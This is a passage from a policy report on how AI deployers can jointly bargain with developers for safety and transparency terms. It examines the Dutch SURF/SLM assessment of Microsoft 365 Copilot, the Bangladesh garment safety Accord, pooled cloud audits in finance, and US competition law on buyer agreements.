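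The coalition's questions about the underlying model therefore go to the wrong company. If 30 vendors build on one model, the coalition gets 30 blank answers, all of which the developer could fill with a single answer. Some of the people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed suggested adding standard entries for the most common models, because "everyone is using GPT". These entries could contain whatever the developer has already published, but someone would have to ask the developer for the rest. A coalition of over 850 agencies is in a better position to do that than a ten-person company that sells software to permit offices.

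The form has been more useful for starting conversations. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. An agency that reads a vague claim about "human review" at least knows what to ask next. This is some progress. Kuehnert and colleagues cite an earlier study of records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that governments lacked even basic information about the systems they were using.

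Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition to add independent audits, trials and tests rather than certify products based on the FactSheet alone. They also suggest that governments tell each other how products have performed. This is attractive because agencies can do it without the vendor's help, as long as their contracts allow it.

### The Dutch assessment of Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It can search an organisation's files and messages to write a summary or draft an email. Microsoft built it on OpenAI's models, so Microsoft was also acting as an integrator, though a far larger one than most companies in the American registry.

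Dutch public bodies examined the product jointly, through two organisations. SURF is the IT cooperative of education and research institutions. SLM (strategic supplier management), a team at the Ministry of Justice and Security, handles central government's dealings with Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon. In 2024 the two produced a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) with help from the consultancy Privacy Company. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a DPIA before an organisation uses personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. Computable, a Dutch IT magazine, reported that the 213-page assessment listed four high risks and seven groups of smaller ones.

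The assessment worked much like a pooled audit, and a university that wanted Copilot only had to add an assessment of its own uses.

IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, summarised the four high risks:

* When employees asked to see the data that Microsoft held about their use of Copilot, they got incomplete and unintelligible results.
* Copilot could produce false information about a person, and users might not notice. Microsoft maintained that the answers were becoming more reliable, but did not show customers its measurements. It also revealed too little about the filter that blocks some of Copilot's answers.
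* Microsoft did not document exactly which personal data it collected about the use of the product.
* Microsoft could keep those data for as long as someone remained a user, plus 180 days. For a long-serving employee this might exceed ten years, and the longer the data existed, the greater the chance that somebody could work out whom they described.

Most of this concerns privacy, but the complaint about accuracy resembles the safety terms deployers might want from a developer. It is in effect a request for test results and an explanation of how a safety filter behaves.

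On December 17, 2024, SURF published the assessment and advised against using Copilot for now. VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) passed the advice on to school boards the next day. SURF said it would withdraw the advice if Microsoft took suitable measures against the four high risks.

SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo dated December 18, gave similar advice to central government's IT chiefs. SLM considered that organisations could not yet use Copilot lawfully, but it allowed existing pilots to continue if they were small, well supervised and not aimed at processing personal data. IBD softened the advice further for municipalities. It saw little risk in uses such as writing a notice about a local event, and warned mainly against using Copilot with personal data.

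None of these bodies could forbid anything, and organisations still had to weigh the matter for themselves, as the Dutch news site PONT Data&Privacy noted. The Dutch campaign was therefore a joint negotiation backed by a recommendation to refuse, which a university could ignore without breaking a promise. It is unclear how many universities ignored it.

### What Microsoft changed

SLM had contacted Microsoft repeatedly before December and suggested ways to reduce the risks, but the company had made no concrete commitments and had agreed only to hold talks from January. After the advice became public, Aleš Holeček, one of Microsoft's chief technology officers, sent SLM a letter with promises on all four risks, each with a deadline of April 4, 2025. Belghmidi published the letter in *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*.

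| High risk in December 2024 | What the assessment asked of Microsoft | What Microsoft promised | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users cannot properly see their own data | Give access to the diagnostic data | Consider better formats and write a reading guide | Low |
| False personal data in Copilot's answers | Explain how the filter works | Discuss an industry standard, look into ways for customers to check accuracy, explain its principles | Medium |
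| Unclear which data Microsoft collects | Document the data publicly and adequately | List more detailed categories, with purposes and usual retention times | Low |
| Data kept for too long | State how long it keeps each kind | Keep diagnostic data for at most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |

The 18-month limit was a definite rule, and for some employees it replaced a period of more than ten years. But on accuracy, Holeček mostly promised to talk and investigate. He also wrote that he expected SLM to amend its assessment to show that Microsoft had addressed the concerns.

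De Ranitz later announced in *Microsoft Update* that Microsoft believed it had dealt with all four concerns before the deadline, in a way that would benefit all its commercial customers. A Spanish insurer that uses Copilot, for example, may have gained a shorter retention period without knowing that SURF exists. The Dutch institutions paid for the assessment and went without the product, or at least were supposed to, while other customers got the result for free. The Dutch were evidently willing to accept this, perhaps because they had to assess the product anyway.

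SURF did not accept Microsoft's verdict in April. SURF changed its advice only on September 11, 2025, after what the trade news site PPC Land described as extensive negotiations. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), published with SURF's permission, gives the reasons. Two of the four high risks had fallen to low and two to medium, leaving two medium risks and nine low ones.

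Microsoft had kept its promise on retention, but the assessors thought 18 months was too long. On accuracy, they were still waiting for more information about the filters, options to adjust them or turn them off, and user interface changes that Microsoft had announced but not yet made. They could not yet verify some of Microsoft's other measures.

SURF now advised institutions to exercise restraint and consider limited use. Even the low risks would stay low only if each institution took its own precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to Bing and checking the quality of work done with it. SURF also asked institutions to send it copies of complaints about false personal data. Over time, these could give the buyers evidence on accuracy independent of Microsoft. SURF planned another assessment after six months and warned that the medium risks might return to high if Microsoft did too little.

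In an update of May 27, 2026, Kimmijser (2026), in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reported that SURF and SLM had left their advice unchanged. The same two medium risks remained, and the retention limit was still 18 months. Nearly a year and a half after the first assessment, the Dutch buyers had won clearer documentation, better access to data and a limit on retention, but not a shorter limit or an agreed solution to the accuracy problem.

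### How the two sides described the outcome

Microsoft and the Dutch buyers agreed on the ratings but drew different conclusions from them. On September 15, 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that SLM and SURF "advise responsible adoption". The same day, Privacy Company summarized SURF's position as amber lights and a call for restraint. By May 2026 Microsoft was calling the assessment "completed", and Kimmijser wrote that all four high risks had been "mitigated or reduced", which is accurate but obscures that two were still open. In September, Kuipers (2026) reported in *Eerste UT’ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* that SURF still saw privacy risks despite Microsoft's improvements.

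SLM and Microsoft also disagreed about who was responsible for the remaining problems. SLM had blamed the high risks mainly on Microsoft's lack of transparency. In his letter, Holeček attributed part of the problem to SLM's "confusion" over one of Microsoft's categories of data. Microsoft also argued that customers share responsibility for accuracy, since they have to teach their staff that Copilot predicts text and can be wrong. SLM partly agreed, and its memo told organisations to train their staff and tidy up access to their files. But only Microsoft had measurements of how often Copilot was wrong about people, and a university could not get these by training its staff.

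The assessment had become useful to Microsoft by then. Kimmijser pointed out that Copilot was the only AI product in the Netherlands to have gone through a full DPIA. A supplier has more reason to cooperate with an assessment if it can advertise the result. But buyers may come to prefer the supplier they have already examined, even where a competitor's product would have passed more easily.

### Why the Dutch buyers got further

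Lack of rivalry probably helped both groups get started. San José could tell other cities about its trouble with vendors without revealing a commercial secret, and no ministry had to fear that another would gain an advantage by using Copilot first. But lack of rivalry cannot explain the difference between the groups, because American cities compete as little as Dutch universities do.

Having one negotiator explains more, but not everything. SLM was already negotiating for central government in 2024, when Microsoft was offering nothing concrete. The situation changed in December, when SLM and SURF told their members not to use the product. Holeček wrote that Microsoft wanted SLM to be able to "advise positively" about Copilot, so the advice evidently mattered to the company. The American coalition has nothing similar to offer. It can invite a vendor to complete a form, but its members buy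 separately, and nobody can promise that they will start buying once the vendor publishes its test results.

SURF and SLM got results only after they went public with the assessment. Microsoft may have feared losing Dutch sales, but publication also embarrassed the company and gave every privacy regulator in Europe a 213-page list of complaints. The order of events does not show which of these pressures made Microsoft give in.

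The law also strengthened the Dutch buyers' position. When the municipality of Haarlemmermeer asked the Dutch data protection authority whether it could use Copilot, the authority replied that Microsoft's lack of transparency did not release the municipality from its duties under the GDPR. According to Security.NL's *Haarlemmermeer moet extra maatregelen nemen voor gebruik Copilot*, the authority told the municipality not to start using Copilot until it had taken further measures, and warned that its planned use would otherwise probably be unlawful.

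The GDPR gives public bodies a private benefit from refusing (the *a* of the threshold game), because an institution that waits avoids breaking the law even if Microsoft never concedes. SURF and SLM therefore mainly had to tell their members what the law already required, rather than persuade them to make a sacrifice for the group. An empty FactSheet does not by itself expose an American city to comparable legal risk when it buys the product.

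The law cannot be the whole explanation either, since the GDPR applied to Microsoft's customers all over Europe, and did so before December 2024. The law also narrowed what the Dutch buyers could demand. SLM had started a second study, which the law did not require, of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights other than privacy, but halted it because the available method did not suit a general-purpose AI system. The four demands and the negotiation came only from the privacy study, which the law required and which had an established method.

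Universities also lost little by waiting at first. Copilot was a paid addition to software they already had, and staff could get it only if their employer allowed it, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365’s AI assistant* (2025). A university that followed SURF's advice kept Word, Outlook and Teams, and gave up only a new feature that its staff had managed without. This resembles the partial refusal that would suit banks.

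Waiting has since become harder. At the University of Twente, many employees were already using AI tools that the university did not provide. In September 2026 it announced a Copilot pilot for 250 of them despite SURF's remaining concerns. Its head of information security told Kuipers that it was better to offer the software safely than to hold it back. The university had also considered its own AI model, but running it for everyone would have required far more computing capacity. If SURF now went back to advising against Copilot, it would be asking members like Twente to switch off a tool people had come to rely on.

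SURF negotiated an amended data agreement with Nextcloud, whose office software could replace Microsoft 365. Security.NL's *Nederlandse onderwijssector krijgt groen licht voor gebruik Nextcloud* reports that all the risks found in Nextcloud were low or being resolved. But replacing a whole office suite is a much bigger step than declining an add-on.

The Dutch benefits agency UWV, by contrast, switched to a pilot of Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a different product from the one SURF assessed. About a year earlier, it had given its staff access only to Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. The pilot could run within UWV's existing Microsoft environment and contracts, according to Security.NL's *Minister*. Rotterdam's university of applied sciences first offered its staff and students Copilot because it came with its Microsoft 365 package, its IT director told van Gameren (2026) in *Ik vraag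 dit voor een vriend*. A supplier that already provides an organisation's email and word processor can make its AI the easiest choice, and if a group refuses one of that supplier's AI products, its members may still use another.

Finally, the Dutch buyers asked for specific actions. The assessment matched each high risk with a step that Microsoft had to take to address it. The FactSheet, by contrast, consists of open questions with no pass mark, so "high accuracy" counts as an answer, and nobody can show that the vendor fell short.

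The four Dutch demands show how much precision matters. When asked how long it kept data, Microsoft had to name a period, and the assessors could object that 18 months was too long. The demand on accuracy was vaguer, so Microsoft could answer it with discussions and statements of principle. Microsoft would have found it harder to respond that way to a demand for the share of answers about people that contain an error, measured by a published method.

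SURF has used the same approach with other suppliers. In July 2026, Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported that the software company AFAS was changing its personnel and payroll system after SURF had found fourteen high risks in it. SURF initially found fifteen risks with Nextcloud. Microsoft is much larger than either company, and is the only one of the three with medium risks still outstanding. Three cases are too few to show that size is the reason, but that explanation would fit what the bargaining models predict.

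These advantages most likely worked together. The legal duty and the ease of waiting made the refusal believable, Microsoft knew from the list what would end it, and SURF and SLM could judge whether Microsoft had done enough. The American coalition could adopt a similar list and appoint a negotiator without any change in the law. It could, for instance, choose three facts about the most widely used models, ask the developers for them on behalf of all its members, and advise members to postpone new purchases from any developer that refused. Without a legal duty, though, members would have less reason to follow that advice, and more of them would probably buy anyway.

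### From privacy terms to safety tests

Neither coalition has obtained pre-release safety tests from a frontier developer. The Dutch buyers examined a finished product already on sale and negotiated with its seller, Microsoft. To learn how OpenAI had tested the underlying models, they would have had to approach OpenAI themselves or persuade Microsoft to do so. The American vendors got stuck at this same step.

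They would also have had a weaker legal argument. The GDPR covers a model's behaviour where it affects personal data. A university cannot easily use it to ask whether a model helps people write malicious software, and would not breach it by never asking. For such a demand, *a* would be close to zero for most public bodies, and the group would again depend on members willing to wait for a common benefit. Other laws, or a buyer as large as the US federal government, might supply the pressure instead.

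Neither group consisted of commercial rivals. A university that went without Copilot from December 2024 to September 2025 did not lose students to one that had it. Banks or software companies might lose customers over the same period, and they would then need much larger advantages than those that helped the Dutch.

In the earlier example of ten banks, which left out rivalry, a private benefit of more than 2 was enough to make a bank refuse whatever the others did. With rivalry, a bank that refuses also loses 2.5 to every other bank that keeps the model, and gives up the chance to take 2.5 from every other bank that refuses. Over nine rivals this comes to 22.5, however many of them refuse. The private benefit would therefore have to exceed 24.5, so a legal duty strong enough to make universities refuse might be far too weak to make banks refuse.

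## Competing companies that set joint safety terms for their suppliers

Companies that compete for customers have imposed joint safety terms on suppliers in at least two other markets, despite the temptation to break ranks. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, rival clothing brands signed a contract that obliged all of them to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, and a brand that broke the contract could be punished. In Europe, rival banks and insurers inspect their cloud providers together every year, and none of them would gain anything by dropping out. Competing deployers of AI models have so far produced mainly questionnaires, labels and open letters.

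### Clothing brands after Rana Plaza

Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building that housed garment factories, collapsed on April 24, 2013, and killed more than 1,100 people. Five months earlier, a fire at another manufacturer, Tazreen Fashions, had killed 112. If one brand alone insisted on repairs, it risked paying more for its shirts than its rivals did. Those rivals would also have benefited from the repairs without paying for them, since one factory often sews for several brands.

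Within three months the brands formed two programmes. Trade unions and some 70 mostly European companies backed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will Dueling Standards Improve Worker Safety in Bangladesh?* (2013). Seventeen US clothing companies and six trade associations then announced the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. By 2017 the two programmes together included over 200 brands and retailers (NYU Stern, 2017).

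| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Mostly European brands, with global and Bangladeshi unions as equal parties | Mainly North American retailers, in a company-led programme |
| Enforcement against brands | Binding arbitration | No legally binding agreement with unions |
| Inspection | Independent, covering all members' suppliers | Independent, covering all members' suppliers |
| Running costs | Up to $500,000 a year per brand, depending on how much it bought | Up to $1 million a year per brand, on the same principle |
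| Money for repairs | Brands had to agree prices and terms that made repairs affordable | Loans for factories |
| Identified repairs completed | About 84% after five years | 93% by the end of 2018 |

The two programmes treated factories similarly. An article on the LSE blog describes independent inspections and firmly enforced repair plans in both. The programmes differed mainly in how they held brands to their commitments.

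### How the Accord dealt with defection

A brand that signed the Accord had to require its Bangladeshi suppliers to take part in the inspections and repairs. If a supplier refused, the brand had to warn it and, if the warnings failed, stop buying from it. Every other signatory that used the supplier had the same duty, so the supplier could lose most of its orders at once, and no signatory could lawfully buy its idle capacity at a discount.

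If a brand kept buying anyway, a union could complain to a steering committee with equal votes for brands and unions and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The committee had 21 days to decide. Either side could then appeal to binding arbitration, and a court in the brand's home country could enforce the result.

In 2016 the unions used this procedure against two brands, whose names stayed confidential. They argued at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague that the brands had not made their suppliers repair factories on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

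Rival brands would probably not have brought those cases. Suing a defector costs money and benefits everyone else in the group, so each brand would have preferred to let another do it. The Accord solved this second free-rider problem by giving the right to sue to unions, whose members worked in the buildings.

In the example of the ten rival banks, a bank gains 24.5 by defecting while the others refuse, so a penalty that is sure to be imposed must exceed 24.5 to deter it. If the bank expects only an even chance that someone would bring a case and win, the penalty must exceed 49.

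The clothing brands needed far less than that, because obeying the contract cost them little. A brand that dropped one factory could move the order to another that was making its repairs. Under the Accord, brands also kept buying from a factory with faults while it worked through its repair plan, and they promised to maintain their order volumes for the first two years where this was commercially viable. A factory owner who paid for a new staircase could therefore expect to have customers afterwards.

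The contract bound only the brands that signed it, so a factory that failed inspection could still look for customers among the others. The Alliance narrowed this gap by covering many large American buyers.

### What the two programmes achieved

Inspectors found structural flaws, blocked fire exits, and missing fire doors, alarms and sprinklers, according to Devex's *5 years after Rana Plaza, worker safety has improved*. Factories that did not follow their repair plans could no longer supply members. The 84 per cent for the Accord comes from the same article, and the 93 per cent is the Alliance's own figure from its last months.

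Critics had expected the Alliance to do much worse. In 2013, IFSEC Insider, a fire safety and security trade publication, pointed out that the programme offered loans without guaranteeing that factories would become safe, and did not mention a worker's right to refuse to enter a dangerous building. It quoted Jyrki Raina, head of one of the unions behind the Accord, who called the Alliance a "pale imitation". EHS Today's *One Year Later* (2014) described the Alliance as lacking substance.

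The repair figures do not support this, but they don't show that arbitration was unnecessary either. The programmes covered different factories and reported at different times. Many factories also supplied members of both, so Alliance brands sometimes benefited from the Accord's pressure. The Alliance's founding members were few and well known, which by Olson's reasoning makes a group easier to hold together. A voluntary programme without these advantages might do much worse.

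Deaths in Bangladeshi garment factories fell sharply. Devex reports that 213 fires killed 414 workers between 2006 and 2009. In the five years after Rana Plaza, about 40 workers died in safety-related incidents, according to Christie Miedema of the Clean Clothes Campaign, which had signed the Accord as a witness. Other things changed in those years, including the government's own inspections, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the two programmes.

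Both programmes were due to end after about five years. *Running out of Thread* (Hepburn, 2017), a master's thesis in public policy, looked at how to keep the factories safe afterwards. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while the Accord's brands and unions signed further agreements. A group of AI deployers would also need to plan for its agreement ending, since developers would keep releasing new models after a five-year contract expired.

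Rana Plaza also gave each brand its own reason to act. According to the LSE article, the brands reacted quickly after pictures of the disaster showed Western consumers the conditions in the factories. A well-known brand that stayed out risked losing customers whatever the other brands did. In the threshold game, avoiding that loss is a large private benefit from refusing (*a*), and it came from a catastrophe that no organiser could have planned.

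### Banks and insurers that share an audit

Banks that run their systems on Amazon Web Services (AWS) must each satisfy their supervisors that AWS keeps those systems secure, and they need to examine mostly the same controls. The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group (CCAG), a not-for-profit association of regulated financial firms, examines those controls for its members in a pooled audit.

The members first agree on what to examine and how. They then pool their auditors to assess how the supplier protects data and systems and how its internal controls work. According to the description of a BrightTALK panel with auditors from Commerzbank, a German member, the participants also agree on a compensation structure for the shared work. The financial firms therefore share the cost of the audit. The supplier has to provide staff and evidence, but it can deal with one group instead of many separate auditors.

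AWS completed its fifth annual audit with the group in 2023 and another in 2024. Google Cloud went through one entirely remotely during the pandemic, as Urbas (2021) reported on the company's behalf in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*. Both companies advertise these audits to customers. Their announcements are evidence that suppliers accept pooled audits, but not that the auditors found few problems, because the results go to the participating firms and not to the public.

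European financial rules encourage joint audits of suppliers. The European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing allow banks to use audits organised jointly with a supplier's other customers, and the insurance supervisor's guidelines on cloud services give insurers a similar option. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires contracts for critical or important functions to give the customer a right to inspect the supplier. Shared Assessments (2024), a membership organisation for managing supplier risk, told the US Treasury that from January 17, 2025, DORA would also apply to American financial firms operating in the EU.

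These rules largely remove the temptation to defect. Suppose a bank would pay €200,000 for an adequate audit of its own, while a broader joint audit costs €500,000. Ten banks sharing the joint audit pay €50,000 each, so a bank that leaves the group pays €150,000 more. It cannot skip the audit, because its supervisor expects one, and it cannot read the group's report for free. It also wins no customers from the other banks by leaving, since they all keep using the cloud throughout.

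British firms have started to copy the model. The Chartered IIA's *Heads of internal audit virtual forum*, a note from a meeting of senior auditors, describes a pilot with Google that cost significantly less than separate audits would have. In January 2025, a London guild of technology professionals announced that it and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton had completed a pooled cloud audit for British and global banks (WCIT, 2025).

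*Cloud Outsourcing Issues and Considerations* (2024), from the American Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, sets out the contract terms that a bank should seek from a cloud company. The council has more than 70 member firms and associations. The terms include yearly access to key facilities for each customer and its regulators. The council accepts pooled audits as a useful addition if they have the right scope, but wants each firm to keep a right to follow up on its own risks.

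The council showed a draft to Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft in March 2024, met with them twice and adopted some of their comments. Cloud companies had complained that it was cumbersome to handle different clauses for every bank with the leverage to ask for them, so a common text could save them work too. But the terms are voluntary, and no bank has to refuse a contract if a supplier rejects them. The council concluded that small and medium-sized firms would remain in a weak bargaining position "unless CSPs [cloud service providers] embrace these recommendations". A year later, ABA Banking Journal (2025) still described the 21-page document as a voluntary reference tool.

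Duplication remains common even with these arrangements. FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software for finance, complains in *Common Cloud Controls* (2026) that banks and insurers keep rebuilding evidence about identical controls. A pooled audit saves its members money, but every firm outside the group still has to ask the same questions.

### What deployers of AI have asked for by themselves

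In finance, the most developed joint work on AI is again a set of common questions. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, published its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* in 2024. The guide's questionnaire helps a firm decide how closely to examine a vendor. The answers do not produce a risk rating, because firms differ in size and in how much risk they will accept, so two banks can get the same answers from a vendor and reach opposite decisions.

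Financial firms have also wanted a standard label for generative AI products since at least early 2024. The Washington Times (2024) reported that they had told the US Treasury that something like a nutrition label would help show what data a vendor had used to train its system. In September 2026, Crosman (2026) wrote in *Do banks need a nutrition label for their AI model data?* that the FSSCC's version, which describes data and its sources, was starting to take off. The label took two and a half years to get that far, even though it doesn't require any firm to give up a model.

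The council and financial regulators also worked together on a common AI vocabulary and a framework for managing AI risks, which the U.S. Treasury published in February 2026. These documents cover what a bank should do about AI, but the bank is responsible for getting the necessary facts from the developer.

The newest group has shifted its attention from developers to the government. FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council in November 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). In an open letter, they argue that companies that use AI have been left out of the debate on AI policy. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, told Mills that developers must report incidents to regulators but do not have to tell the businesses that use their models.

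That complaint describes a shared safety term almost exactly. Together, the seven companies are important customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they could ask both developers to put incident notices into their contracts. So far they have sought influence in Washington instead, where a new rule would bind every developer and no member would have to threaten to stop buying. The members come from different industries, so they mostly do not compete with each other. A group with one large company from each industry may be easier to form than a group of seven banks.

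Bailey also worried that a developer might abruptly shut down a model after an incident while companies depend on it for critical work. Deployers want safety problems fixed, but they also want the model to keep running, so a group could split over a term that lets an outside evaluator halt a release.

Hospitals have also turned to the government. The American Hospital Association told the US health department that developers may treat parts of their algorithms as proprietary, which makes it hard for hospitals to find flaws or notice when a model's performance drifts. Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption* reports that the association wants the department to support standards for developer transparency.

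Eight companies, including Salesforce, Atlassian and Docusign, formed a lobby group for integrators, the AI Integrators Council, in June 2025. According to ExecutiveBiz's *8 Companies Launch AI Integrators Council to Guide AI Policy* (2025), they asked the White House to recognise integrators as a distinct part of the AI supply chain. They would be useful allies for deployers, since many vendors cannot answer questions about a model until its developer has answered them.

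### Groups that include AI vendors

Several better-known coalitions have vendors among their members. In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) had more than 3,000 health systems, technology companies and patient advocates as members. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) described its plan for a network of laboratories to test medical AI. CHAI has also designed a model card, which is a short standard description of an AI product, and a registry where hospitals can compare the cards. Healthcare Dive reports that the registry is free and open to developers that have not joined the coalition.

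Hospital support grew from twelve health systems backing the cards, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *12 health systems back AI ‘nutrition labels’*, to 36 backing the registry by June 2025. But CHAI said in slides presented in January 2026 that vendors share as much as they can "without compromising IP" (intellectual property). Vendors can therefore decide which facts are too sensitive for the card. The GovAI Coalition's form has the same weakness.

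In August 2026, twelve US health systems that care for nearly 20 million patients a year formed a consortium with Aidoc, which sells diagnostic AI. Sutter Health's *Twelve U.S. Health Systems and Aidoc Unite* (2026) presents it as a way to make diagnosis safer and faster. The members all use Aidoc's platform, which makes it easy to compare experiences but, as ICT&Health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* points out, means the consortium does not offer a vendor-neutral comparison of competing systems. The consortium could still find faults in Aidoc's products, but it is not well suited to organising a refusal to buy them.

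Finance also has mixed groups. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) came out of a meeting where banks, cloud companies and suppliers of generative AI discussed the rules on supplier risk. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spent the summer of 2026 recruiting for the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which JPMorgan had helped to found. According to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*, the effort involved contacting over 40 companies, including banks, utilities, airlines and IT companies. Its aim is to share information about AI risks and safeguards and to work with the government on them, not to set terms of purchase.

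Also in August, OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies signed an open letter calling for collective action on cyber defence (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*). Developers and deployers both want to stop hackers, but their interests conflict over who should pay for tests or bear the cost of a failure, so a group that includes both is unlikely to press those issues.

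### No joint refusal so far

As of early December 2026, no group of competing companies is publicly known to have refused a frontier model over safety terms. A private agreement could have gone unnoticed, particularly since some contracts restrict what customers may say about a developer, but a refusal large enough to cost a developer serious money would be hard to hide. Competitors also have a legal reason to hesitate, since the advertisers' alliance GARM shut down after a company affected by its work sued it.

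In the spring of 2026, banks competed for access to Mythos, an Anthropic frontier model that worried their industry. Anthropic had limited access to the model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, to its partners in a security project and about 40 other organisations. JPMorgan was a partner from the start. Some banks without access questioned whether this gave JPMorgan an advantage, according to CNA's *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said everyone was trying to get access, though he agreed with limiting it for the time being.

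The banks partly wanted Mythos for defence, because attackers might soon have similar tools. Refusing it would therefore harm a bank more than losing a customer assistant would, since a bank that held out for better safety terms could end up less secure than its rivals. The developer can also easily divide a group by offering early access, which is worth a lot to a bank and requires little from the developer.

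Individual companies do refuse developers when their own business is at stake. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) relays reports that a large US financial firm, a large utility and an enterprise software company each turned down requests for their data because they feared it would help train a future competitor. Each could protect its own data without the others joining in. Even so, the refusals show that banks have something developers want besides subscription fees. A group could offer data for testing in return for published results, although its members would first have to trust the developer with that data.

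### Where the comparisons break down

Bangladesh had thousands of garment factories, most of them small next to the brands they supplied. Losing one factory had little effect on a brand, but a factory that lost its Accord customers might have had to close. Banks are in nearly the opposite position with frontier developers. There are few leading developers, each has customers in every industry, and a bank that drops the best model may have no equal substitute.

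Deployers could still borrow the Accord's selective refusal. A group of banks could set one standard for all the leading developers and stop buying only from those that fail it. Suppose at least one developer passes, its model is as good as the others, and switching to it costs a bank 2. A loyal bank then loses no customers to a defector, and a penalty just above 2 is enough to keep it in the group, compared with 24.5 when it has to go without a good model. If every developer fails, the group could set deadlines for improvement and keep buying in the meantime, as the brands did. But its threat to leave at the deadline would be less believable than theirs, because its members would have no equally good model to switch to.

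Cloud computing is the closer comparison on this point, since it also has a handful of very large suppliers, some of which sell AI models. Having few suppliers helps with inspection, because a group could examine five developers far more thoroughly than the Accord could examine its more than 1,600 factories. But the cloud companies agreed to audits by customers whose regulators expected those customers to have audit rights. The AI developers' standard contracts allow inspections only of data protection, so a pooled audit of model safety would need new terms.

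A similar agreement among AI deployers would also need something definite to inspect. An engineer can see whether a fire exit is blocked, check its width against a building code, and come back in a month to check the repair. Nobody has a comparable code for the behaviour of a language model. A model can pass a thousand test questions and fail the next one, and an update can bring back a fault that had been fixed. The 84 per cent of repairs completed under the Accord has no real counterpart for a model, because nobody can list all its faults.

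Some terms are easy to check, as fire exits were in the factories. A group of banks can check whether a developer published its test results before release, gave an outside evaluator access for an agreed number of weeks, or reported an incident within 48 hours, and an arbitrator could rule on any of these. But these terms are less closely tied to safety than the factory terms were, because everyone understood how a blocked exit kills people. A developer could meet all of them, and its model might still give a bank's customers ruinous advice that none of the tests had covered.

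## What competition law allows buyers to do together

When rival banks agree on what to demand from a developer, competition law applies to their agreement even if its aim is safety. In the United States and the European Union, most joint work is lawful if it doesn't involve prices and each bank still decides for itself what to buy. A joint refusal to buy is harder to defend. The closest precedent is the social media company X's lawsuit against its advertisers. A judge dismissed the case, but the advertisers' group had shut down more than a year and a half earlier.

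### How US courts judge agreements among buyers

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable agreements. They condemn a few kinds, such as price fixing between competitors, *per se*, meaning without considering the members' market shares or justifications. They judge other agreements case by case under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, usually by proving that its members have market power, and the defendants can reply that it also helps competition. A private plaintiff that wins gets three times its losses and can collect the whole sum from any one member of the group.

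Buyers, like sellers, can break competition law by fixing prices. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court ruled against California sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay farmers for beets, even though the victims were suppliers and not consumers.

An agreement about quality can also count as price fixing. When durum wheat ran short, American pasta makers agreed to use a blend that was only half durum. A federal appeals court held the agreement illegal in 1965 because its purpose was to hold down the price of durum. An agreement among ten banks to use only a developer's cheapest model until the developer lowered its fees would be illegal for the same reason, even if the banks called it a safety policy.

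Courts used to treat many group boycotts as unlawful per se. The Supreme Court narrowed that rule in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). A purchasing cooperative owned by about 100 office supply shops had expelled one of them without a hearing, and the expelled shop called this a boycott. The Court held that the per se rule did not apply unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that a shop needed to compete. It noted that such cooperatives can make small shops more efficient by letting them buy and store goods together. A group of deployers could therefore probably expel a member that defected, as long as that member could do business without belonging to the group.

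The next year, in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists*, the Court considered dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers, which wanted to use them to check whether treatments were necessary. The Court declined to apply the per se rule, which it said was mainly for firms with market power that boycott suppliers or customers to keep them from dealing with a competitor. It still ruled for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because the dentists had stopped competing over something their customers wanted and had no good justification.

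Deployers, like the insurers in that case, are customers asking for information. If the leading developers agreed among themselves to withhold their test results from customers, the decision would be a strong argument against the developers.

The dentists had also argued that insurers might misjudge patients' needs from X-rays alone. The Court rejected this argument, and in 1978 it had rejected a similar one from engineers who had banned competitive bidding because they said cheap engineering was dangerous. Under the rule of reason, a defendant has to show that its agreement helps competition, not just that it protects the public. Banks would therefore do better to argue that published tests let customers compare models than to argue that safety matters more than competition.

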